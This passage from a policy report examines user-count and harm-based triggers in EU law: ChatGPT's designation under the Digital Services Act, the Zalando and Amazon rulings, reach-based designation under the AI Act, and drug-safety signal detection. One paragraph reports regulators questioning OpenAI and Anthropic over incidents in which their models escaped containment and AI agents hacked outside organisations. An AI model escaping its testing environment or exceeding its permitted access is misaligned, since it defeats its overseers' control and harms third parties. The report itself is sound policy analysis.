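The regulator could also have called ChatGPT a platform instead of a search engine, because users can build custom versions of it, which resemble the material people share on other platforms. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at The Future Society, an AI governance organisation, proposes treating ChatGPT as a hybrid of the two categories and reports that the regulator was unsure. Platforms are a type of hosting service, and hosts are generally not liable for illegal material from their users unless they know about it. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that the platform category would have given OpenAI this kind of protection.

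The Commission's published reasoning is very short. Its press release explains that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web". The Commission also noted that ChatGPT was already subject to the general duties for search engines. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, both the Commission and OpenAI, in its transparency reports, had treated it that way since 2024. That makes the ten months harder to explain. Perhaps officials wanted a decision that would survive in court, since companies had already challenged several earlier designations.

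Whatever the reason, counting users did not cause the delay, since OpenAI supplied the numbers and the Commission accepted that they were above the threshold. Anyone designing an impact trigger for AI may need to define the service as carefully as the threshold. A new law could avoid this dispute by naming AI assistants directly, though officials would then have to decide whether an assistant inside an email program or a phone counts as a separate service. The next chatbot with a search feature should be easier to classify, because the Commission now has a precedent.

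In November 2025, while ChatGPT's designation was still undecided, the European Commission concluded that the Act's existing categories could accommodate new technology and that 45 million users was the right threshold. It added that it might revisit its conclusion about the categories because of generative AI in its next evaluation, due by November 2027.

### Which parts of ChatGPT the designation covers

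The designation certainly covers ChatGPT's search function. From January, OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of that function, pay for audits and give researchers access to data. It must also publish an archive of its advertisements, which it began showing to European users in August 2026.

It is less clear whether the designation covers ordinary conversation. Stan reads it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational function. Vermeulen and Lemoine find that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which the Commission based on the app's social network and not its private messaging. In January 2026, the Commission similarly based its designation of WhatsApp on the 51.7 million users of Channels, the app's broadcasting feature.

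Even on the narrower reading, the chat function may still be partly covered. A designated company must assess risks that come from the design of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as such a system. They also argue that a serious assessment of search would have to examine the model, because the way it is trained affects which sources it selects and how it presents them. The Commission could investigate both, since its press release describes its new investigative powers as extending to "any related system" where applicable.

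If a teenager talks to ChatGPT every night about feeling hopeless and the model never searches the web, those conversations add nothing to the number of search users. The Act requires OpenAI to assess risks to minors and to mental well-being, but the Commission has not publicly settled whether that duty covers these conversations. If it decides that they fall outside the designation, the number of search users will have triggered stricter rules only for search, while a use that may be riskier stays under lighter rules.

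A count of ChatGPT search users also leaves out people who use OpenAI's models through other companies' products. This omission is reasonable in the DSA, which regulates services, but it would be a serious gap in a law meant to track a model's reach. The AI Act has its own user criteria for models.

### Zalando, Amazon and the courts

OpenAI's figure was so far above the threshold that the counting method hardly mattered, but the method was very important for Zalando, a German online fashion shop that the Commission designated in April 2023.

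Zalando sells its own stock and also lets outside sellers offer goods through its Partner Programme. Only the second makes it an online platform, because that activity involves storing information from others. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month, which was nearly twice the threshold. Zalando argued for about 30 million, well below the threshold, which it estimated from the partners' share of sales.

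In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). The Act counts everyone who sees the outside sellers' information, whether or not they buy, so sales were the wrong measure. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen that information. For some products, Zalando and its partners shared one page with the same pictures and text, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million visitors as exposed to the outside sellers' information.

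Zalando could have counted only the people who had seen its partners' offers if it had a reliable way to identify them. It had none, so the larger figure stood. That seems a sensible rule, since a company could otherwise gain by keeping poor records. The rule could also matter for smaller AI services. For example, a chatbot might have 60 million monthly users, of whom its developer estimates that 30 million use its search feature. If the developer could not separate the two groups in its logs, the Zalando judgment suggests that the Commission could count all 60 million.

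Zalando's second complaint, which is harder to dismiss, was about how users are counted. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, said that the Commission had designated Zalando by its visitors but other businesses by their users, Pinsent Masons reported when the company brought the case. The DSA allows the Commission to adopt detailed rules on counting, but it has never done so. Providers choose their own methods, so their totals are not always comparable, A&L Goodbody warn. The court held that the law was still certain enough. It said that providers must pick a reliable method that does not underestimate their users, and that any rivals who count badly are failing to comply with the Act, which does not make the Act flawed. Zalando replied that the ruling left the method unclear, and it appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando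 filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*).

Amazon challenged the user threshold itself and offered no competing user count. It argued that the provision setting the threshold violated fundamental rights, including the freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. The General Court rejected this argument on 19 November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025). The court accepted that the duties are costly and interfere with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, but found the interference justified. It reasoned that legislators have wide discretion and that a threshold based on user numbers is not arbitrary, because a platform with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal content.

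This test was fairly easy to meet, because the court asked whether legislators had made an obvious mistake and did not have to find that user numbers are the best guide to danger. Zalando had argued that user numbers are a poor guide, since a shop that vets its sellers may be safer than a smaller site that does not. In both cases the judges answered that wider reach makes any failure larger, which is also true of a well-run service.

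Amazon has also appealed, as Tar reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (2026). Appeals to the Court of Justice concern only points of law, so the judges will not re-examine user counts. Their view of the threshold still matters to OpenAI, because the provision Amazon challenged is also the legal basis for designating ChatGPT.

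## Reach and observed harm in the EU AI Act

Like the Digital Services Act, which counts a service's users, the AI Act has triggers based on impact, although its compute threshold gets more attention. The European Commission can impose stricter duties on a general-purpose model partly because many businesses or people use it. It can also add a type of AI system to the Act's high-risk list partly because such systems have already harmed people. By late November 2026, it did not appear to have done either.

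### Designation below the compute threshold

A general-purpose model can enter the stricter tier in two ways. It may have high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP. Otherwise, the Commission may decide that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to these, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. (The Service Desk is the Commission's help site for the law.)

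Before making that decision, the Commission must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act, gives in full. Five describe the model itself:

- its number of parameters
- the size or quality of its training data
- its training compute
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- its results on capability tests, including how autonomous it is and which tools it can use

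The remaining two are about use. One is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market, which the Commission must presume once the model has been "made available to" at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the Annex sets no figure.

A model with more than 10,000 business users meets one criterion for the stricter tier, but the Commission must still make an "overall assessment" of all the criteria before placing it there, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* explains. (Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.) A developer can estimate from its compute, but not from its number of business users, whether the stricter duties will apply.

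The words "made available to" are also open to dispute. Suppose a cloud company with 30,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a new model to its catalogue. On a literal reading, the presumption applies that day, before any customer has sent the model a query. The trigger would then measure potential use and could apply at release, much earlier than most impact triggers. If officials counted only the businesses that had signed up for that particular model, they would have to wait for adoption. A very popular open model, by contrast, could have almost no registered business users, because businesses that download it and run it on their own computers may never register with anyone.

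The AI Act's exit rule is less specific than the Digital Services Act's, under which a designation ends after a full year below the threshold. To end a designation under the AI Act, a developer must wait at least six months after the decision, then ask the Commission to reassess its model and give new reasons. Falling use might be such a reason, but the Act does not specify how far use would have to fall.

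The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but left Article 51, the designation procedure and Annex XIII unchanged. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) sets out the amendments.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The panel may issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Those conditions include an equivalent impact, so wide use could be part of the grounds.

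A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, which means at least 31 members if all 60 seats are filled. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, then has two weeks to decide how to respond. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the office to request documents from the developer, evaluate the model, ask for corrective measures, or close the alert without doing anything. An alert places no new duties on the developer unless the Commission then designates the model.

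The panel also depends on the AI Office for evidence. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to request information from a developer, but the Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. Panel members who suspected that a model had millions of European users might be unable to confirm it without the Office's help.

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that in July 2025 the Commission planned to rely on these alerts to monitor models during the year before it gained its full powers. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, the date of the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), two months before gaining those powers.

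There is no sign that the panel has issued an alert or that the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November 2026, mentions neither. This is weak evidence about alerts, because the panel sends them through a secure channel. A designation would be easier to detect, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk.

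The panel has instead helped with a case that began with observed events, contributing questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. A count of users would not have identified this danger, because the problem arose in testing. Officials could also ask the companies what had happened without first designating anything.

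### Is wide use enough?

The Act's definitions make it doubtful that the Commission could designate a model for its reach alone. Article 3(65), as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The definition then lists reach as one way such a risk can have a significant impact on the EU market. On this reading, a three-year-old model with fifty million users poses no systemic risk because it no longer matches the most advanced models.

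Article 51, however, suggests that a model can qualify without frontier capabilities. Otherwise, the words "or an impact" would add nothing, and the two criteria about use would have little purpose. One sentence in Recital 111 supports both views. Its premise is that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", but it then states that a model presents such risks if it has those capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recital 110 adds that systemic risks increase with both capabilities and reach, which is compatible with either view. A court may use recitals to interpret an article, but not to override it.

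Article 51 also has a drafting gap. It refers to an impact equivalent to what its first condition sets out, but that condition sets out only capabilities. Officials would have to decide how many users are equivalent to a frontier capability. According to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026), developers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means, so officials may not have a settled definition to work from.

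The most detailed study of the question is *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), which four outside researchers wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They conclude that the Act allows officials to consider reach, and they propose it as one criterion among others, which is easier to defend than reach alone. Wide use could plausibly be the deciding factor for a model whose capabilities are close to the frontier. A designation based only on user numbers would invite a legal challenge, and the outcome would be hard to predict.

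In its guidance on AI agents, the Commission emphasises capabilities. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" in a designation. The first designation under Annex XIII may well be based on evidence of such capabilities.

Even if a designation based on reach survived in court, it might achieve little. The Act requires the developer of a designated model to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it defines these as risks specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities could argue that there are no systemic risks to assess. The developer would still have to protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, but these duties would do little about the effects of wide use.

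### What reach means and why it might matter

Röttger and colleagues define reach as the number of people who directly interact with a model. This includes people who type questions into a chatbot and developers whose software sends requests to the model. The researchers exclude people who are exposed only indirectly, such as those who read an article written by AI or whose email passes through an AI spam filter, because counting them would put nearly every internet user within the reach of every major model.

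The exclusion makes reach countable but leaves out people who may have the most at stake. If three thousand landlords use a model to screen a million tenants, its reach is three thousand. The Digital Services Act uses a broader count, which includes people who only see what others have posted on a platform. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that a model can also pose systemic risks because of where organisations use it, such as in hospitals or the financial system, but they leave those risks out of their study.

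Their concern is bias that spreads through ordinary use. A model affects what information its users see and how topics are presented to them. The effect on one person may be tiny, but it could add up over millions of conversations. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it, one that repeats gender stereotypes in stories, one that treats American customs as the norm, and one that gives misleading answers about climate change.

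These harms do not require an advanced model or a malicious user. Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and they expect these harms to be less severe than those of dangerous capabilities. But they consider harms from reach far more certain, and "almost certainly materialising right now". Their evidence is limited for such a strong claim, because the study gives examples of bias but does not measure how much any model has changed its users' opinions. The argument is still plausible enough to justify checking the most popular models. Regulators can use user counts to help decide which models to test, although the counts do not show whether a model is biased.

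### Counting a model's users

People use a model either through a user interface, such as a website or phone app, or through an API (application programming interface), which lets other software send requests to the model. Röttger and colleagues assess several ways to count these users.

| Possible measure | Main defect | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Registered users of an interface who send the model more than N requests in a set period | Few, since one account is usually one person | Use |
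| Internet addresses that send more than N requests through an interface without registration | One person may have several addresses | Use where there are no accounts |
| API users who send more than N requests | One account may power an app with many users | Use together with the app's own count |
| API keys | One user can create many, and they are not tied to one model | Reject |
| Total API requests | One user can send a great many | Reject |
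| Public data, such as downloads, web searches and news coverage | Shows popularity, not use | Reject |
| Surveys of the public | People often do not know which model they are using | Reject |

N is the number of requests that separates real use from a single try. The researchers don't set its value, but they want it above one and low enough to include casual users.

A regulator needs to know when a model's use in the EU rises above a threshold and when it falls below it again, and cannot tell either from a download total. Public data can be collected without asking the companies, but some measures, such as downloads, do not exist for closed models, and others, such as mentions on social media, are easy to inflate.

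Surveys would free the regulator from relying on companies' figures, but the Act classifies individual models, and people who know they use ChatGPT may not know which model or version answers them. The regulator would also need to survey a large, representative sample of Europeans very often, perhaps every month, which would be expensive. Röttger and colleagues conclude that only the companies offering the models can supply the figures. Outsiders would therefore find the figures very hard to check, a weakness their method shares with most existing triggers.

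### A monthly report from every large host

Under their proposal, any company that makes a general-purpose model available to enough users would report each month how many people had used it. This would include companies that host other developers' models. Amazon would report users of Anthropic's Claude on its Bedrock service, and a start-up that hosts Meta's open Llama models would report theirs. Companies that run models on private networks for their staff would also report if they had enough users. The regulator would add up the figures for each model. Developers of open models cannot see how much their models are used elsewhere, but the totals would capture much of that use. They would miss individuals who run a model on their own computers, though the researchers expect such use to be too small to matter.

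The proposal needs two thresholds. The first determines which companies must report, and the researchers expect it to be in the thousands of users across all the models a company offers. That would cover hundreds of companies. The researchers prefer counting users to measuring revenue or employees because even a small company can serve many people. A company above the threshold would keep reporting until it could show it had fallen below. The second threshold determines when a model's reach counts toward systemic risk, and would probably be in the millions of users.

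These figures are only orders of magnitude, because nobody has the data to set exact values. Röttger and colleagues suggest that companies start reporting several months before the regulator fixes the thresholds. The regulator could then set the reporting threshold to cover, say, 90 percent of all use or the hundred largest providers.

Adding up user counts from different companies counts some people more than once. Suppose three apps use the same model and have 3 million, 2 million and 1 million European users. The regulator would record 6 million users, but if half the users of the two smaller apps also use the largest one, the true figure is 4.5 million. The model would then be wrongly counted as exceeding a threshold of 5 million. The researchers expect double counting to be negligible overall, but it could matter for a model near the threshold. Removing the duplicates would require companies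 to match their users' identities, which raises privacy problems.

Switching between models also complicates user counts. A developer may replace the model behind its chatbot every few months, or send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, so the count for each model can rise and fall even if the chatbot keeps the same users all year. A regulator using this method would need a rule for when two versions are the same model.

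Röttger and colleagues do not say whether the Act lets the Commission demand these reports. They use "provider" for any company that makes a model available to users, but under the Act a provider is generally the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Commission's power to request information from model providers may therefore not cover a company that only hosts someone else's model, and the EU might have to amend the law to collect complete figures.

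### Would the stricter duties reduce bias?

Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the Code of Practice, which describes how developers can meet their duties under the Act. The drafters had deliberately narrowed the main list of systemic risks to four types, all of which come from frontier capabilities. Risks to democratic processes and non-discrimination appeared only among further risks that developers might consider.

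Some of the duties do little about bias, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft and running simulated attacks, which are designed mainly to find dangerous skills. But the researchers find most of the duties general enough to work for either kind of risk. For example, a developer must write a report on its model's risks, and could include tests for political bias alongside tests of whether the model helps with weapons. The main obstacle is therefore the choice of risks, because a developer that did only what the draft emphasised could comply without testing for bias.

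A reach criterion would also have drawbacks. It would bring more companies under the Act and could distract the AI Office from the most dangerous models. The Office would need staff who understand social effects as well as security, and disputes over political bias could make the law more contentious. Röttger and colleagues do not try to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits. They show how officials could measure reach, but do not establish that officials should use it as a trigger.

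### Adding uses to the high-risk list

The Act also regulates AI systems, meaning finished products, separately from the models inside them. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Companies that build systems for these uses must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and technical documentation.

*Article 7*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets the Commission add a use to the list if the systems are intended for one of the areas already in the Annex and their risk is at least as great as that of the systems already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission must consider eleven criteria, two of which resemble impact triggers. One is how much people have used a system or are likely to use it. The other is whether its use has already harmed health, safety or fundamental rights, or has raised significant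 concerns that it will. The evidence may include "reports or documented allegations submitted to national competent authorities".

This is a fairly low standard of proof. The Commission need not wait for a court to find that a system caused an injury, and it can act on likely harm before anyone has been hurt. But the Act does not specify how many reports are enough or how to weigh them against criteria such as the system's benefits and the remedies already available in EU law. Companies therefore cannot predict when the Commission will act, and people who have been harmed have no way to require it to act.

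The limit to existing areas matters more. Annex III's area on essential services already covers AI used to price life and health insurance. If reports showed that similar tools discriminated in home insurance, the Commission could probably add that use. But if hundreds of families reported that a companion chatbot had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, the Commission probably could not use Article 7, however strong the evidence, because companionship does not fit easily into any of the eight areas. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would have to change the law.

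The Commission may also remove a use that no longer poses significant risks, provided that this does not reduce the overall level of protection. The rule for removals is as open-ended as the rule for additions. An addition or removal takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

The 2026 amendments did not change the wording of Article 7, but they postponed it, along with most of the rules on high-risk uses, until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. Article 97 gives the Commission the power to change that list for five years from 1 August 2024, with automatic renewal unless Parliament or the Council objects. If the Commission must wait until Article 7 applies, it cannot use this power for the first forty months of those five years. Even if it may act sooner, the companies concerned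 will have no high-risk duties before December 2027.

The amended Article 111 creates a further gap by exempting high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their designs change significantly afterward. Suppose a tool released in early 2027 causes so much harm that the Commission adds its use to the high-risk list in 2028. The tool could remain exempt even though new competitors would have to comply. The gap may be small for software that developers redesign often, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

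### Action against a single system

Authorities can act against a dangerous system without waiting for a change to the list. Under Article 79, a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, must evaluate an AI system if it has sufficient reason to think the system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. Reports of harm can supply that reason, and the Act sets no minimum number of users or injuries. If the authority finds that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country. Other governments and the Commission then have up to three months to object.

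Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. The authority must order the company to remove the risk. This is the Act's most direct link between risks that emerge in use and a new duty, but the duty applies only to that system. It does not bring the developer's other products, or similar products from its rivals, under stricter rules.

The amendments changed who enforces the Act against many of the most popular systems, though they did not rewrite Article 79. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large under the Digital Services Act, which uses a threshold of 45 million users. If Zalando, a designated platform, built a shopping assistant on another company's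 model and added it to its site, the AI Office would supervise the assistant. The user threshold therefore helps decide who enforces the AI Act, but it does not add to the duties under the Act.

Central supervision may slow the response to local harm. A national authority that suspects a breach by one of these systems can ask the AI Office to investigate, but the Office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

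A new ban also takes reported harm into account. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built to make such images. It also covers general-purpose image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the generator lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct "observed or reported misuse". A company that receives reports of such images and doesn't fix the fault therefore risks its generator becoming illegal.

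## How drug regulators turn reports of harm into action

Drug regulators have worked for decades on the question of how many reports of harm justify action, which the AI Act leaves open. In what is called pharmacovigilance, they collect reports of suspected side effects after a medicine goes on sale and use a low statistical threshold to choose which patterns to examine. Experts then judge whether the evidence justifies a warning, a restriction or a withdrawal, rather than withdrawing a drug after a fixed number of injuries.

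### Why trials miss rare harms

A drug trial usually includes a few thousand people, but a successful drug may reach millions. The rule of three estimates how much risk a trial can miss. If none of n patients suffers a particular harm, the 95 percent upper bound on its true risk is about 3/n. If each patient's risk is p, the chance that all n escape the harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

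Suppose a company tests a drug on 3,000 patients and none develops liver failure. The true risk could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If two million people then take the drug, as many as 2,000 could develop liver failure. To lower that upper bound to 1 in 10,000, the company would need to test 30,000 patients.

The rule applies only to harms that never occur in the trial. If people also suffer the harm without taking the drug, researchers have to compare two groups, which usually takes more patients. Trials are also short and often leave out the older and sicker people who will later use the drug.

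### From one report to a new warning

Suppose a patient in Lisbon develops colitis, an inflamed bowel, soon after starting a new cancer drug. The doctor can report the case to the national regulator or the company on suspicion alone, without proving that the drug was responsible. Whoever receives the report must send it to EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, within 15 days if the case is serious and 90 days if it is not.

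In 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which runs the database, received 1,765,581 reports about medicines on sale, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). About 6 percent came from European patients and consumers. The reports concerned only about 1.1 million cases, because one case can produce several follow-up reports. Staff also had to check more than 200,000 pairs of possible duplicates to count the cases accurately.

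Software then summarises the reports for each substance every one, three or six months, and reviewers look for signals, which are patterns that suggest a possible new harm and call for investigation. In 2025 EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals, of which 68 percent came from the database and most of the others from scientific journals. They closed 894, kept 99 under observation and were still working on 175 at the end of the year. They passed the other 33 to the EU's expert committee on drug safety, and national regulators sent it another 27.

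Of those 60 signals, 26 led the committee to recommend changes to the product information for doctors and patients. One of these concerned colitis in people taking the cancer drug mogamulizumab. The committee decided that routine monitoring was enough for 12 others, and 21 assessments were unfinished at the end of the year. The remaining signal, about elderly people who needed hospital treatment after a chikungunya vaccine, led to a referral, which is a formal EU review of a medicine's benefits and risks. After a referral, regulators can restrict a medicine, suspend it or withdraw it from sale. They can also write directly to doctors, as they did in 2025 about the effects of clozapine, a schizophrenia drug, on white blood cells.

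Regulators need experts because an individual report rarely shows what caused the harm. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events* describes a trial of albiglutide, a diabetes drug, in which investigators did not know which patients had received it. They attributed five deaths to the treatment, but three of the patients who died had been taking a placebo.

An EU pilot that began in 2018 required makers of selected substances to monitor EudraVigilance and notify regulators of any signals they validated. By the end of 2025, they had sent 61 standalone notifications. Regulators considered 13 of them valid and eventually confirmed one. The EU has now dropped the requirement for standalone notifications, although companies still submit regular safety reports.

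### The proportional reporting ratio

Regulators know how many reports they have received about a drug, but they often do not know its exposure, meaning how many people took it and for how long, so they cannot calculate a rate of harm. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) does not require exposure data because it compares reports with other reports. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tested it on the British database. The figures below are invented.

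| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 12 | b = 388 | 400 |
| All other drugs | c = 500 | d = 99,500 | 100,000 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (12/400) / (500/100,000) = 0.03 / 0.005 = 6

Liver failure makes up 3 percent of the reports about drug X and 0.5 percent of the reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 6. Evans and colleagues required at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what we would expect if the drug and the reaction were unrelated. Chance alone produces a value above 4 slightly less than one time in twenty. Drug X has a value of about 49, so it meets all three criteria.

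A PRR of 6 does not mean that drug X multiplies the risk of liver failure by six. If another 400 patients reported nausea, liver failure would make up only 12 of 800 reports and the PRR would fall to 3, although the drug would be no safer for the liver.

The criteria also produce many false leads. Evans and colleagues applied them to 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. Doctors already knew about 70 percent of these side effects, and another 13 percent probably came from the patients' underlying illnesses. Only 17 percent, or about 82 signals, needed further evaluation. That rate is acceptable when a signal only leads an expert to read some reports, but it would be a poor basis for suspending sales automatically.

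Researchers still use these criteria, sometimes with extra safeguards. For example, *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* adds a correction for testing many combinations of drugs and reactions at once. EMA tested PRR screening on data from 2003 to 2007, when regulators added 532 side effects to the product information of 191 medicines. The screen would have found problems earlier in about 54 percent of cases involving a clinically important reaction, according to PharmTech's *EMA Database Aids Safety Monitoring*.

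The choice of threshold matters more than the choice of formula, according to EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017). Reviewers get more alarms than they can investigate if the threshold is too low, and find side effects late or not at all if it is too high. The guideline also warns that the number of reports can jump because a new drug is selling quickly or because the press has publicised an unfounded fear.

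### RotaShield

The United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine for infants against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, on 31 August 1998. In its trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants had intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel folds into the next, compared with one of 4,633 who did not receive the vaccine. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated group, but with only six cases the difference could easily have been chance. The package insert listed intussusception as a possible side effect, and the government's vaccine advisers recommended watching for it.

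American doctors, parents and manufacturers report suspected side effects of vaccines to a national database called VAERS. According to *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, investigators began work on 27 May 1999, after VAERS had received nine reports of intussusception, a bowel blockage, in infants given the rotavirus vaccine. By 7 July there were 15 reports. Twelve of the infants had become ill within a week of a dose. Eight needed surgery, and all 15 recovered.

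These reports did not show that the vaccine was dangerous. Some infants develop the blockage anyway, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year in New York. Parents had given their children about 1.5 million doses, and the weeks following those doses add up to about 29,000 years of infant life. At New York's rate, 14 to 16 infants would have had the blockage in the week after a dose by coincidence. The number of reports was no higher than that, as CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* acknowledges. (CDC, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, is the main US public health agency.)

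CDC nevertheless recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July, less than eleven months after licensing. It knew that VAERS receives reports of only some cases, so the true number could be much higher. It also had early results from two studies that did not depend on voluntary reports. At Kaiser, a health system in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, compared with 45 among children who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota, the rate in the week after vaccination was 292. Both studies were too small to be conclusive, but their results were consistent with the reports. A pause also carried little risk, because in most of the country the next rotavirus season was four to six months away.

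Larger investigations confirmed the danger. In the two weeks after the first dose, the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level, and the vaccine caused one or two extra cases for every 10,000 infants, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*. That is too few to stand out in a trial with 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

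That outcome depended on how deadly and treatable the disease was, as well as on the number of injuries. Rotavirus killed about 20 American children a year, and doctors could prevent most severe complications by giving fluids by mouth. Worldwide, it killed an estimated 600,000 children a year. A country with less access to treatment could reasonably have kept the vaccine on the same evidence.

### Rofecoxib

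The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, in May 1999. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate in 2004 that about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks or strokes. But those trials had lasted only three to six months and involved patients at low risk, according to *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it*.

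Merck then ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 patients took either a high dose of rofecoxib or an older painkiller, naproxen. The results, published in November 2000, showed about five times as many heart attacks with rofecoxib. Merck argued that naproxen protects the heart and that rofecoxib was safe. VIGOR could not settle the question because no patients took a placebo. In April 2002 the FDA added the findings to the drug's label. The label change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose, according to David Graham, an FDA scientist who had studied the drug (Graham 2004, *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*).

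In September 2004 another Merck trial compared rofecoxib with a placebo and found more heart attacks and strokes from the eighteenth month onward. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September, more than five years after approval. Graham estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States, based on the risks seen in Merck's two trials. A report on his own study of Kaiser patients put the number at nearly 28,000, which he considered extremely conservative.

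Both Kweder and Graham described evidence from trials and patient records, not from doctors' spontaneous reports. Berman (2021) notes that heart disease is a leading cause of death, which makes a drug's role in a heart attack harder to recognise than its role in a rare event. If a 70-year-old with high blood pressure has a heart attack, the doctor already has an explanation and may never suspect the painkiller.

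Statistical screening has the same difficulty. Suppose heart attacks make up 5 percent of the reports about other drugs and 7.5 percent of those about drug X, or 30 out of 400. The PRR is 7.5/5, or 1.5, which is below the usual threshold of 2, even though drug X has ten more heart attack reports than the 20 expected. Liver failure in the earlier example also had ten more reports than expected, 12 instead of 2, but its PRR was 6. The same number of extra reports therefore produced a signal for the rare harm but not for the common one. Graham's study found that low-dose rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attack and sudden death to 1.5 times that of its main competitor, an increase of a size that this threshold can miss.

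Spontaneous reports work best for harms that are otherwise rare, appear soon after a dose and are unusual enough for a doctor to suspect the drug. They work poorly for a modest increase in a common illness, especially if the illness takes months to appear. Such an increase can injure far more people than a rare harm does.

Poor detection explains only part of the delay, since VIGOR's results came out nearly four years before the withdrawal. Graham blamed the FDA's structure, because the office that had approved the drug also decided whether to act against it. In his view, that office demanded near certainty that the drug was harmful. Kweder replied that the agency had pressed for better evidence. Observational studies had disagreed, and smoking, high blood pressure and aspirin use made them hard to interpret.

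Neither official mentioned a level of measured risk at which the FDA would have had to act. A rule that set such a level might have taken rofecoxib off the market sooner. But if officials had needed more reports than chance would produce before acting, RotaShield would have stayed in use in July 1999, when they were right to stop it.

### How many harms go unreported

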